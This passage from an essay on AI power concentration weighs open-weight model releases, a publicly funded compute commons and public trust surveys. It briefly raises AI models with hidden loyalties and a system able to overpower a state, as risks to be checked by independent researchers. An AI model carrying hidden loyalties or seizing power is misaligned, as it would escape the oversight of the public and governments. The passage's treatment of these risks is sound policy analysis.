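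**Open-weight release** spreads power most directly, and in an idealised race model, sharing all research immediately also removes the reward for getting ahead. In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, asked American policymakers not to restrict open models, according to News Anyway. Anthropic didn't sign. But the cost of chips limits who can run such models. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that revived the argument, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte each, they would fill about 15 192-gigabyte Nvidia B200 chips. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that, but an ordinary person could not. The owner of 100,000 chips could run thousands of copies. Publishing a model therefore protects better against a single dominant company than against a small group of rich ones. It also gives terrorists and criminals access to the model's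 capabilities.

**Public computing power** would let outsiders do some frontier research without joining a company. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, wants a research commons in which universities, companies and charities share frontier-scale computing power, partly funded with public money. He does not want openness at all costs. He compares the commons to the early internet, where engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept the basic technology open to everyone, though large telecoms and computing firms had reasons to close it. His companies would benefit if more good AI were freely available, but the argument for a commons doesn't depend on his motives.

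The comparison with the internet is only partly convincing, because nobody needs billions of dollars to use an open protocol, whereas a frontier model has to be trained repeatedly at rising cost. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the biggest laboratories' budgets. The commons could still do work those laboratories neglect, such as looking for hidden loyalties or testing safety claims, and its researchers could publish the results without an employer's permission. That would weaken premise 4, because people could influence AI without leading the market. A government that paid for all the computing could reward its friends with access, so the commons would need several funders and an independent committee to decide who used it.

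These options can be combined. Several firms under a common limit on pace, with a public research commons to check them, look safer than any single custodian. Abandoning that arrangement would also be easier than breaking up one huge project. But if the leader's advantage suddenly became overwhelming, the other firms could do little to check it. Rules on internal use of the newest models therefore matter more than the exact number of firms.

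### Whom the public trusts

Surveys show no clear public mandate for any firm or government. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-nine per cent said "not too much" or "none", and 62 per cent gave one of those answers about the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In spring 2025 Pew asked roughly 30,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

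Both surveys are older than the attack on Hugging Face and most of the other events that have made AI companies look dangerous. Neither included a question about who should control a system that could overpower a state, and people may trust the European Union to write rules without wanting it to run a laboratory. Americans doubted the government about as much as they doubted companies, so their doubts about companies don't mean they want the government to take over. Altman says that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI. A survey can't settle them, but firms that want to lead on the public's behalf could start by asking people plainly whether they want a private company to have this power at all.
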